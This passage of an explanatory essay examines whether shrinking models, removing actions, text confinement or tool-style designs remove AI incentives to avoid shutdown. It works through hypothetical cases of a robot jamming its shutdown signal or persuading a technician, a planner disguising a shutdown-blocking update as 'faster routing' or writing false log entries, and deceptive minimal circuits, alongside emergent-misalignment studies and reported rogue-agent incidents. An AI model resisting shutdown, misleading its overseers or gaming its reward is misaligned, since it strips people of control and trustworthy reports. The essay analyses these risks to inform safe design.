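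A size limit also works against search, because a smaller model can represent fewer algorithms and so is less likely to be able to represent one that searches. Training by small improvements may also never reach a search procedure if partial versions perform badly. Shrinking a policy class therefore excludes elaborate planners but favours compact policies among those that remain, and we can't tell from the theory which effect is stronger for a given network.

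### Penalizing length or computation

In the maze, following the list takes one step per junction, while exploring wastes steps on dead ends. Penalizing the program's length pushes training towards the explorer, while penalizing the computation it uses pushes training towards the list, because the searching then happens once, during training, instead of every time the program runs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesize that penalizing description length favours learned optimizers and penalizing running time disfavours them.

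Neither penalty ensures that a learned optimizer has the right objective. Many more objectives match the intended one only during training than match it everywhere, so the shortest objective that fits the training data is probably a wrong one. Penalizing running time is, in their phrase, a "double-edged sword", because a learned optimizer can save time by pursuing a stand-in for its goal directly, as people seek food and avoid pain without calculating how many descendants they will have as a result. Similarly, training under a tight limit on running time might make a robot value staying on for its own sake, so that it doesn't have to work out each time why staying on helps.

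### The debate over minimal circuits

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) considered a purer form of the problem in *Open question*. He asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a given task could be a "daemon", meaning an agent with its own goals that solves the task only while doing so serves them. A boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, here without loops, so the number of gates measures the total computation. Christiano suspected not, because a daemon uses gates to work out whether it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could leave those gates out and always predict well.

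In the comments, Wei Dai gave a counterexample based on evolution. A minimal circuit for leaving many descendants would do better to pursue useful subgoals directly, such as tasty food and friends, than to derive them from a master goal. It would then keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer led to descendants. Christiano agreed, and distinguished *upstream* daemons, which pursue something that causes good performance, from *downstream* daemons, which perform well because doing so helps them get something else, such as survival. Christiano's original argument applies only to downstream daemons.

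Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that a minimal circuit could still produce deceptive behaviour, such as performing well in training in order to pursue other aims later. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that, for some family of tasks, the smallest circuit works by learning. It searches for a good model for the task at hand and then runs that model. Classifying images from a set of labelled examples might be such a task.
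2. Suppose that for at least one task in the family, the model it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine the whole family into one large task that starts by drawing one of the original tasks at random.
4. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit as before, so it runs the deceptive model whenever that task comes up.

The argument works because the fastest way to search for a model doesn't necessarily find the fastest model. A strict limit on the circuit doesn't apply to the models the circuit finds, so the limit doesn't rule out a model that uses extra computation to check whether it is still in training.

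One commenter rejected the first step, arguing that a program with good policies built in would be faster than one that has to learn them, because it could identify the task and run the right policy. In the commenter's view, people use machine learning because they can't write the direct program, not because learning is the fastest solution. Hubinger replied that a giant table of answers needs very many gates, and that a learning algorithm would be hard to beat on a large enough family of tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter dropped the table but still expected a combination of good heuristics to beat learning. Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption about search. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then some single task also has a deceptive smallest circuit.

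If its first two suppositions can hold together, Hubinger's argument shows that minimizing computation doesn't *guarantee* safety. It doesn't show how often they do, and nobody in the exchange produced a circuit of this kind. The question also has limited practical relevance, because ordinary training doesn't select for speed within a pass. In a standard network of fixed size, one pass through the layers takes about the same computation whatever the weights are. Christiano noted that almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity instead, which is when a compact search looks most attractive.

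### Avoiding an off switch by rote

Christiano's shortcut could also produce shutdown avoidance. A large planner might avoid the technician because it calculates that it would make fewer deliveries if switched off. A smaller policy could skip that reasoning and follow the rule "if the technician is within three metres, drive away". In the four-outcome world, the equivalent rule is "press R first", which takes one bit. If avoiding the technician earns more reward in training, shrinking the policy may remove the calculation but keep the behaviour. The robot would then be disposed to avoid shutdown without representing any reason to do so.

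This rule is much less dangerous than a planner because it does nothing about a shutdown signal sent by radio or a technician who approaches unseen. But only an extremely tight limit on parameters would exclude it, and such a limit would also exclude most useful behaviour.

### Thirteen trained numbers

With large language models, "few parameters" often means few *trained* parameters. A common technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that W′ = W + AB. If W has d rows and k columns, A is d by r and B is r by k, where r is the *rank* of the adapter. For a matrix of 5,000 by 14,000, which has 70 million entries, a rank-1 adapter has 19,000 trainable parameters.

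Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a decomposition of W that finds the directions in which W acts most strongly. Each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the model wrote four answers to each problem and received a reward for each one that exactly matched the correct result. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training 120 raised it to 95. Supervised training on example solutions reached 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 with 120. Morris and colleagues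 suggest that a right-or-wrong reward contains little information beyond what the task requires, whereas a model trained to imitate written solutions must also fit their irrelevant details.

The gain on GSM8K depends on the test conditions. In a second series of experiments, the model scored 88.2 per cent before training and 91.8 per cent after training 13 parameters. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose more, from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters.

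Thirteen 16-bit numbers have at most 2^208 settings, or about 4 × 10^62, which is a small policy class for a neural network. But every policy in it also uses the 7.6 billion frozen weights. Choosing the trained numbers resembles the robot's choice among 101 programs. Morris and colleagues propose that the network already contained the knowledge to solve the problems and that training changed only its style, such as by making its answers longer. They also found that larger networks need fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance. The most capable systems may therefore be the ones with the fewest trained parameters.

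A tiny update does make it possible to prove a limit on how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves such limits using the same method, which can train as little as a single number. The rough reason is that 26 bytes can't store the answers to thousands of problems, so a high training score must reflect something more general. But the guarantee only applies to new problems drawn from the same source, so it doesn't cover what the model does when somebody tries to switch it off.

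### Broad misalignment from small adapters

Training only a few parameters can also produce unwanted behaviour. Researchers who trained GPT-4o only on insecure code found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including suggestions of violence and arguments for eradicating humanity. They called this *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues (not the Turner of the power-seeking theorems) built simpler "model organisms" of the effect, using harmful medical, financial and sporting advice. According to the literature review in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the effect holds across model families and sizes, even when only a single rank-1 adapter is trained.

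Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) repeated the rank-1 experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on risky financial advice and sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. Broad misalignment appeared soon after training began. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove it, and the model then seemed to resist renewed training on bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. So a rank-1 adapter can produce broad misalignment, but the apparent strength and permanence of the effect depend partly on superficial features of the data.

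Training fewer parameters can even make matters worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. When they trained only a rank-32 adapter, 3.4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent when they trained all the weights. Their explanation is that training can fit the insecure code with few parameters by strengthening a "misaligned persona" already present in the network, whereas training every weight leaves room to learn only the narrow coding habit. This resembles the maze, where the more general solution was also the more compact one.

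But the pattern depends on the data. When Drake and Eberstadt used openly harmful medical advice, training all the weights produced misaligned answers about 19 per cent of the time. These adapters also don't all learn the same thing. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for bad medical and bad financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent.

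### When the whole network is smaller

Restricting the adapter leaves the large network in place, so shrinking the network itself is a fairer test of small policies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used rank-32 adapters to train 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings in eight categories, including power-seeking and self-preservation. The paper compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to isolate the effect of the insecure code.

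Only two models became more misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in one of the two runs. Across these models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. The susceptible models had on average learned 93 per cent of the coding task before the broader misalignment appeared, so stopping training early usually prevented it with little loss in what they learned of the task.

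This is the best evidence here that a smaller network is safer, but it applies only to insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, and it gave misaligned answers about 24 per cent of the time. The type of misalignment may also depend on the training data. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. A high misalignment score in a small model trained on bad advice is therefore weak evidence that the model would resist being switched off.

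## Does taking actions away remove the incentive?

Designers can limit the actions available to an AI instead of shrinking its network. Removing the delivery robot's jamming radio takes away its ability to avoid shutdown but not its incentive. Locking the parcel room at night would leave the robot able to stay on but with little to gain from doing so.

In the four-outcome world, the agent starts at s0, where L leads to "off" and R leads towards B, C and D. Each row of the table below removes at most one action.

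| Action removed | Outcomes the agent can reach | Share of reward functions for which it avoids "off" | Share for which staying on would be better, if it were possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | off, B, C, D | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| R at s2 | off, B, C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| R at s1 | off, B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| R at s0 | off | 0 | 3/4 |

Removing R at s0 is like taking out the radio. Shutdown becomes certain, but for three-quarters of reward functions, the agent would take the missing action if a fault restored it. Removing R at s1 is like locking the parcel room. The agent can still stay on, but B is its only option if it does.

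### How much does a shorter list of outcomes help?

If a patient optimizer can reach one outcome after shutdown and k others only by staying on, and each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it avoids shutdown for k/(k + 1) of reward functions. This is the same count as for small policy classes. The table below applies it to worlds of different sizes. For rewards drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, the table also shows how much reward the agent gains on average from being free to stay on, and how often it avoids shutdown if doing so lowers its reward by 0.5.

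| k | Share that avoids shutdown | Average gain from being free to stay on | Share that avoids shutdown at a cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.749 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.740 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.659 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.281 |

Cutting k from 1,000 to 10 removes 99 per cent of the outcomes that require the agent to stay on, but the share that avoids shutdown only falls from 0.999 to 0.909. It reaches 1/2 only when a single such outcome is left, and an AI with so little to do would rarely be worth building.

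The formula rests on strong assumptions. The agent knows how its world works, can reach every outcome with certainty and always picks the best one. It doesn't discount future reward, and it gets no reward along the way. Avoiding shutdown always succeeds and carries no penalty. The final column shows that adding a penalty makes a large difference. With 1,000 outcomes available, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the share by 25 percentage points, while removing 990 of the outcomes lowers it by only 9. Penalizing resistance to shutdown may therefore lower the share more than taking away most of what the agent could do afterwards.

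Alex Turner's essay *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* discusses the general form of this count. Suppose shutdown leaves 2 possible outcomes and staying on leaves 51. The larger set contains 25 separate copies of the smaller one, so at least 25/26 of the rearrangements of any reward function favour staying on. Turner conjectures that the true bound is slightly higher, 51/53. Both bounds depend on the ratio of the two numbers, so doubling both numbers leaves the bounds unchanged. A restriction that merges outcomes evenly on both sides, such as a blurrier camera, may therefore leave the incentive just as common as before.

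In 2023 Turner added a note saying the essay was correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner wrote that real policies aren't optimal, and that a reward function usually serves to update the network during training, not as the agent's goal. These are good reasons not to read 0.909 as the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown. The formula still describes what would serve an ideal optimizer's goal, and it shows that shortening the list of outcomes has little effect on that.

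Even one weak action can give an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose shutdown gives each of three outcomes a 1/3 chance. An agent that stays on can either leave those chances unchanged or move 10 percentage points from the second outcome to the first. Setting aside agents that value the first two outcomes equally, half of Tarsney's random agents prefer the first outcome to the second, so they gain by staying on. The other half do equally well either way, because they can stay on and leave the chances unchanged. If those agents choose by coin toss, three-quarters of all the agents stay on.

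However, this action is worth at most 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, so a small loss or a slight risk of something worse would be enough to deter the agent. Tarsney shows that only a position that widens an agent's range of lotteries in every direction gives every agent with any preferences a reason to accept a small enough risk. Taking actions away can therefore make an incentive much weaker without making it much less common.

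### Who decides how many outcomes there are?

These figures all depend on how one counts outcomes. Thorstad's Dreamland, which replaces one shutdown state with a large network of idle states, seems to show that the modeller can get any answer by dividing up the world differently.

Turner replies that the agent's interface settles the count. A trained policy takes an input, such as a camera image or a game screen, and produces an output, such as a number from 1 to 10 that goes to a motor. Once engineers have chosen the input and output encodings, the environment determines which input follows each combination of input and output. If the next input depends only on the current input and the latest output, the result is a Markov decision process, with no further choices for the modeller to make.

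How many endings Pac-Man's "game over" screen represents depends on what the agent's input distinguishes, which one can check. The input does not distinguish a trillion endings. If it did, designers could give each one its own reward, and most reward functions would favour dying.

Removing an action from a restricted AI changes the decision process itself, and engineers can work out the effect before they run the agent. For example, if a robot's motor controller no longer accepts the "call the lift" command, the robot can't reach any state on the upper floors unless it has another way up.

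A critic of this argument replied that it only moves the subjective choice, because somebody still has to choose the interface. Pac-Man's designers could give the agent three inputs: the start, death by ghost and everything else. Surviving and dying would then each lead to one outcome, so neither would have an advantage. But an agent that can't tell one part of the maze from another will play badly, so designers who want good performance will choose a finer encoding. Turner accepts that more than one interface is possible. Predicting what an agent will do requires asking which interface its designers are likely to build and which rewards they are likely to use with it. Thorstad, a sceptic, makes the compatible suggestion that technical assumptions about a system's architecture may play a major role in whether some power-seeking arguments succeed.

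### The chatbot and the action log

A harder objection concerns a chatbot that works as a salesperson. Suppose its state is all the text that it and the customer have written, and that it can keep adding messages after the customer closes the window. It can always choose among the same number of next messages. The possible conversations then form a tree that branches equally everywhere, and every state has the same power if the rewards for different states are independent draws from one distribution. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect this chatbot to seek power. Yet a sufficiently capable chatbot might make more sales by manipulating customers or acquiring resources.

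The critic extended the point to any environment by adding a log that records every action the agent chooses. The log affects nothing else, but each sequence of actions now leads to a different state, and the states again form an evenly branching tree.

In the four-outcome world, suppose the agent always makes three key presses, and a log records them all, even those after shutdown. Of the eight possible logs, four begin with L and so include "off", and four begin with R. If each log has its own independent reward, the agent avoids shutdown for only half of reward functions, down from three-quarters. If the reward depends only on which of "off", B, C or D the agent ends at, the share returns to three-quarters. If each log has its own independent reward but the log stops at shutdown, one log includes "off" and four don't, so the share is four-fifths.

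Turner accepts the arithmetic but denies that it is a problem. When goals can depend on the whole record of actions, it is easy to write one that rewards any chosen sequence, such as pressing L three times. Goals spread evenly over all such records don't favour staying on. But the goals people want to give an AI are much more structured and mostly concern the world, not the record. A real record, such as security camera footage, also differs from the imaginary one because it doesn't include the choices of an agent that no longer exists. In the pure-text model, nothing that happens can change the chatbot's ability to produce text, so it can't gain or lose power.

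The critic answered that a log need not be a separate object. If the state of a detailed model is the position of every atom, one might be able to infer the agent's past actions from the present state, so the model would already contain a log. It would be strange if that made instrumental convergence disappear from the real world. The critic proposed weighting each goal by how likely people are to encounter an AI that pursues it, with simple goals getting more weight. Turner replied that the definition of power can include such weights, but that it was not obvious they would have the desired effect, since some simple goals also depend on past actions.

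Turner and the critic never settled which weights are right, and the calculation can't determine them. An equal count over every describable goal is a poor guide to the goals an AI will have, as the critic says, and Turner is right that the pure-text model contains no shutdown, no resources and nobody who could interfere. But limiting an AI's output to text does not limit what its goal is about. If a chatbot's reward is the money that customers pay, its goal depends on customers and payments, so we can't use a model that leaves them out to work out whether the chatbot has a reason to manipulate anyone.

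### Tracing paths from a decision to a goal

One can look for such reasons without counting goals. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. One node stands for the agent's decision, at least one for its utility (the quantity it tries to maximize), and the rest for other variables, such as whether the robot is on. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

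An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if influencing X is one of the ways in which its decision affects its utility. To test for this, start with the agent's best decision. Then suppose that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while the best decision keeps all its other effects. If expected utility changes, the agent has the incentive. (If several decisions are equally good, the test has to succeed for all of them.)

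Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to utility. The incentive cannot arise without such a path, whatever the numbers are. A path guarantees only that some numbers would produce the incentive, and the actual numbers might not.

The diagram for the robot with its radio has two paths:

- robot's action → jamming → shutdown → deliveries
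- robot's action → route → deliveries

Suppose the robot makes 3 deliveries if the technician switches it off in the evening and 10 if it stays on. It does best by jamming the signal, which lets it make 10. If shutdown instead happened as it would without jamming, the robot would make 3. The numbers differ, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on shutdown.

Removing the radio cuts the first path. Shutdown now happens whatever the robot does, both numbers are 3, and the incentive is gone. The robot still has an incentive on its route, as it should.

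But the arrow from shutdown to deliveries is still there. If the robot could choose whether to stay on, it would gain 7 deliveries. This gain is the *value of control*, which doesn't depend on whether the agent can control the variable. An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can affect the variable and that doing so serves its goal. Taking actions away removes only the first condition.

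Now suppose that the robot, still without its radio, writes a status message every evening, and that the technician reads the message before deciding whether to switch it off. The diagram gains a path:

- robot's message → technician's beliefs → shutdown → deliveries

If a message about urgent parcels persuades the technician to leave the robot on 40 per cent of the time, its expected deliveries rise from 3 to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8. The robot then has an instrumental control incentive on shutdown again, even though the radio has not been restored. It also has an instrumental control incentive on the technician's beliefs, because they lie on the same path. Honest messages may be the best way to influence those beliefs, but nothing in the diagram ensures this.

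The company could cut this path by having the technician follow a fixed timetable for shutdown, regardless of the messages. But then the technician couldn't use the messages even when there is a good reason to leave the robot on, such as a parcel of medicine that somebody needs that night.

The other way to cut a path is to change the goal. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that chooses which posts to show people and tries to maximize clicks. The posts can influence a user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. Their proposed redesign leaves the system free to show the same posts but rewards it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on, and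 its predictions don't reflect the effects of earlier posts.

The system might still change people's opinions as a side effect, because the criterion covers only influence that serves the goal. The criterion also can't be used to compare the strengths of two incentives, because the diagram is the same whether a message keeps the robot on 40 per cent of the time or once in a million evenings. The analyst also has to know which arrows to draw. Many follow from the design, but arrows that run through people are harder to list, and diagrams of this kind are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

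### Confinement to a text channel

Sealing an AI off from the world except for a text channel goes further than taking out the radio. If the seal works, the AI's decisions can affect the outside world only through people who read its output. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examine an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They regard even this narrow approach as a considerable challenge.

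A system that can only write text still has a very large number of possible actions. The delivery robot has five, while an answer of 1,000 characters, each drawn from 50 symbols, can take about 10^1699 forms. A channel that carries only "yes" or "no" allows two messages, and a series of 20 such answers can take about a million forms. But the number of possible messages is a poor measure of safety, because their effects depend on what readers do with them. A thousand pages have no effect if nobody reads them. If the technician asks the robot "Should I leave you on tonight?" and always follows the answer, a single yes or no determines whether the robot is shut down.

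Even a very narrow text channel can let an AI's decisions affect the world through people who act on its output, and the channel is useful only if somebody does. Operators can weaken this influence by checking answers independently or by asking only questions whose answers have little to do with the AI's own future. They can't remove it altogether and still benefit from the answers.

Confinement depends on what an AI *cannot* do, so it fails if the designers have overlooked a single usable path. In 2026, OpenAI notified over 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical until months later. An agent may thus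 be able to do more than its developer intends, and the developer may not find out for some time.

An AI that *has no reason* to avoid shutdown is safer against oversights of this kind. Shutdown does not affect the goal of the robot that cares only about today's parcels, so an overlooked radio or a persuasive message would not change its incentives. But this protection fails if training has produced a goal other than the intended one, and a trained system's goal is much harder to inspect than its list of permitted commands. Some designs try to provide both kinds of protection by confining an agent to a box and giving it a goal that ends before anyone opens the box.

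## Would an AI that only gives advice have reasons to seek power?

An AI that only ranks and displays plans doesn't need to want anything, so it may have no reason of its own to avoid shutdown. But its plans can still involve avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, because such plans often score best. The danger depends on how the AI scores and describes plans and what people do with them. People also have strong reasons to let the AI carry out its plans itself, and since 2023 they have increasingly done so.

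### Karnofsky's case for tools

The best-known case for such an AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticized a nonprofit working on AI risk for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. The relevant part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, begins with the example of Google Maps. The software scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps isn't trying to increase any quantity through what it shows, so it has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

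Karnofsky describes a tool as a program with two steps:

1. Calculate which action A would maximize a quantity P, given a fixed set of data D.
2. Display A in a form the user can understand, along with its likely consequences and other actions that would give a high P.

An agent does the same calculation and then carries out A. Most software keeps the calculation separate from what follows, so Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always choose to display the result. He therefore thought people should, by default, picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks, as a tool.

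Designers of a question-answering Oracle AI, as usually conceived, must either confine it or give it a goal that makes it answer helpfully. Karnofsky's tool needs neither precaution because it has no goal. It may misread a question and rank the wrong action first, but it has no motive to hide the mistake.

Karnofsky also addressed two obvious worries. If more data would improve the answer, the program reports which data would help and why, rather than collecting them itself, and people decide what to do. If people want to use the program to improve itself, they can run a set number of rounds and stop with a better tool.

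A year earlier, Karnofsky had sketched the program in an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every action on a fixed list, and reports the action with the highest score. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, agreed that it would be dangerous, but Karnofsky worried mostly about a person using it to take over the world. Tallinn pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn it into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the best next step and carrying that step out. His example was a master program that keeps querying it for which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that people wouldn't connect such software to anything that acts until they were very confident this was safe.

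### A dangerous plan at the top of the list

Suppose the delivery company asks a planning program how to get the most parcels delivered over the next 100 evenings. As before, the robot makes 3 deliveries on an evening when the technician switches it off and 10 when it stays on, so changing nothing gives 300. Better routes would raise the total to 400, and the persuasive status messages, which average 5.8 deliveries an evening, would raise it to 580. A software update that makes the robot ignore the shutdown signal would raise it to 1,000, so the update ranks first. Even if staff noticed and removed the update after 20 evenings, the total would be 20 × 10 + 80 × 3 = 440, still more than better routes would give.

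The planning program has no preference about whether the robot or the program itself stays on. It would rank the plans in the same order if it were about to be deleted. It ranks the update first because the company asked for deliveries, and a robot that stays on makes more of them. The reasons for avoiding shutdown that shape its answer therefore come from the company's question.

Karnofsky's answer is that the staff will read the list, see what the update does and reject it. He gave a more formal version in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had used AIXI as an example of a dangerous design. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable explanation of its inputs and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky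 argued that it would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. Karnofsky asked what would happen if programmers had an efficient approximation of AIXI and used it like this:

1. Compute the policy that scores highest on a stated measure.
2. Print the policy in readable form, using a fixed procedure that doesn't maximize anything.
3. Answer questions about the policy's effects, again using a fixed procedure.
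4. If the policy looks destructive, change the measure and start again. Otherwise, carry it out by other means.

Once the system had reliably produced safe policies, its users could automate more of the process. Karnofsky thought this would be safer than trying to prove a design safe before running it, because people would learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that the first problem is the measure being maximized. AIXI can only maximize something about its own inputs, and nobody knew how to make it maximize something in the outside world without fixing in advance how it represents that world. For the delivery company, the input might be the delivery log. A plan that writes a million false entries into the log would then score higher than every plan above.

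Karnofsky answered that Google Maps also has limited inputs and calculates in ways that he couldn't follow, yet it makes good predictions about real roads and explains them with a map. Developers deal with such problems by testing and adjusting. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was too weak to settle anything, because Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. He added that even the program that won Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings blended 107 algorithms, which makes it hard to say why it recommends a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for finding out, and the exchange ended with neither of them persuaded.

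Testing and adjusting works in the delivery example if the staff recognize each bad plan. Suppose ten dangerous plans rank above the first safe one, and the staff have a 90 per cent chance of catching each, independently of the others. The chance that they catch all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so rejecting plans one by one is a weak safeguard. But the staff can also change the question to count only parcels delivered before the technician arrives, which removes the advantage of every plan for keeping the robot on.

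Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) describes a much harder version of the same problem. A superintelligent tool asked how to prevent human suffering might list hundreds of ways to kill everyone, then hundreds of ways to lobotomize everyone, and the good plans might not appear. Armstrong accepts that such a list would be useful, because its readers could correct the measure and try again. But this assumes that they understand the plans and that reading the list is safe.

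### Could the search itself do harm?

Karnofsky's sketch goes through every possible action, which is impossible for any large problem. Yudkowsky points out that even Google Maps can't check every route, so a real planner needs shortcuts, and its answer depends partly on which plans those shortcuts make easy to find. On harder problems, the planner may also have to invent new methods. For example, finding an algorithm that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves took decades of mathematics and programming. To outperform humanity on such problems, a planner would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much more than running a fixed formula over a list of actions.

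Tallinn had a related worry that a system trying to answer a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP, might acquire more computing power if that would help. Karnofsky replied that predicting the result of an action doesn't require performing it. People think about robbing banks without robbing them, and a computer can likewise evaluate a formula without interfering in the world.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises the possibility that a powerful tool AI contains planners. While working out how to plan, a planner could find that resources or freedom from interference would help, and act on this before anyone sees an answer. Gwern thought this was mostly theoretical until the language model GPT-3 turned out to be good at imitating agents, even though it was trained only to predict text.

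These objections establish less than the one about the list. A bad plan can top the list even if the program works exactly as Karnofsky described, but the search itself can do harm only if the program can also affect the world while it is still calculating. Karnofsky's fixed data set D rules out the most obvious way for that to happen. But a modern chatbot that searches the web and runs code while preparing an answer doesn't have a fixed data set. Each search request is an action, though usually a harmless one, so keeping calculation separate from action depends on limiting what those requests can do.

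### Choosing the words

Whether a tool has a reason to mislead its users depends on what it predicts when it scores a plan. It could predict what would happen if people *carried out* the plan or if it *displayed* the plan. Commenters on Karnofsky's and Armstrong's posts noticed this difference. For example, if the delivery company's staff reject the planner's proposal, they change nothing and the robot makes 300 deliveries.

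| Proposal on the screen | Deliveries if staff carry it out | Chance that staff accept it | Expected deliveries if displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better routes | 400 | 95% | 395 |
| Update that blocks the shutdown signal, described fully | 1,000 | 5% | 335 |
| The same update, described as "faster routing" | 1,000 | 90% | 930 |

A program that scores plans by the results of carrying them out ranks the update first, but describing the update misleadingly doesn't raise its score. If the program instead scores plans by the results of displaying them, it ranks the update below the better routes when the description is full, and above everything else when the description is misleading. This program may still have no lasting goals, but it is now an agent that acts by choosing words for their effect on the staff.

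Karnofsky's two steps describe the safer kind of program, which scores actions first and reports them by a fixed procedure. Yudkowsky doubts that a fixed procedure is enough. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves that the protein folds as predicted. The reporting procedure therefore has to select a few facts to show the user, and a good selection depends on what people care about. Yudkowsky's example is a pair of plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't account for the collection's value may leave the destruction out of its report. The omission isn't deliberate deception, but the user still approves the plan without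 knowing all its effects.

If the designers ask for explanations that people understand, the program has to predict how readers will react and choose its words accordingly, so the last column of the table applies again. Armstrong considers judging a summary by whether people in the future would agree that it was good, but a plan could meet that criterion by altering people's minds until they agree. People also can't tell which summaries are best by reading them unless they already know the plan that each one summarizes. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong considers better than nothing but weak security for plans that affect the whole human species.

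The difficulty of checking an AI's advice varies with the question. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a program outputs the two prime factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check the result, so the program's motives don't matter. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a system that has information only about a set of axioms, a statement to prove and its own computing environment, and that returns to its initial state after each problem. Users can check its proofs by machine. They can't check a ten-year plan for running a company this way, because much of the evidence arrives only after people have acted on the plan.

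### What does human approval add?

Armstrong gives one case in which the need for human cooperation helps prevent harm. Suppose a plan is to kill a long list of people one by one. An agent could start carrying it out itself. People following instructions would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop, so the plan would fail and the tool wouldn't propose it. But Armstrong also concludes that if the tool takes into account that people can stop halfway, the plans that score best are those that people never want to stop, or don't want to stop until it is too late. Such a plan might be excellent or just very seductive.

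Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, adds that the AI itself is one of the resources its owner can use. For many goals, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, or to keep coming back to it for advice. In the delivery example, this might mean letting the planning program drive the robot. A commenter objected that a tool asked to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't propose an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the program without limiting the plan it suggests.

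Armstrong is right about that wording, but the commenter's example also limits the goal. If the company asks only about today's parcels, building an agent would probably take longer than delivering them. For a goal such as "as many parcels as possible over the next ten years", building an agent is a natural suggestion. Armstrong claims only that the argument holds in a toy setup and leaves open how far it extends to real systems.

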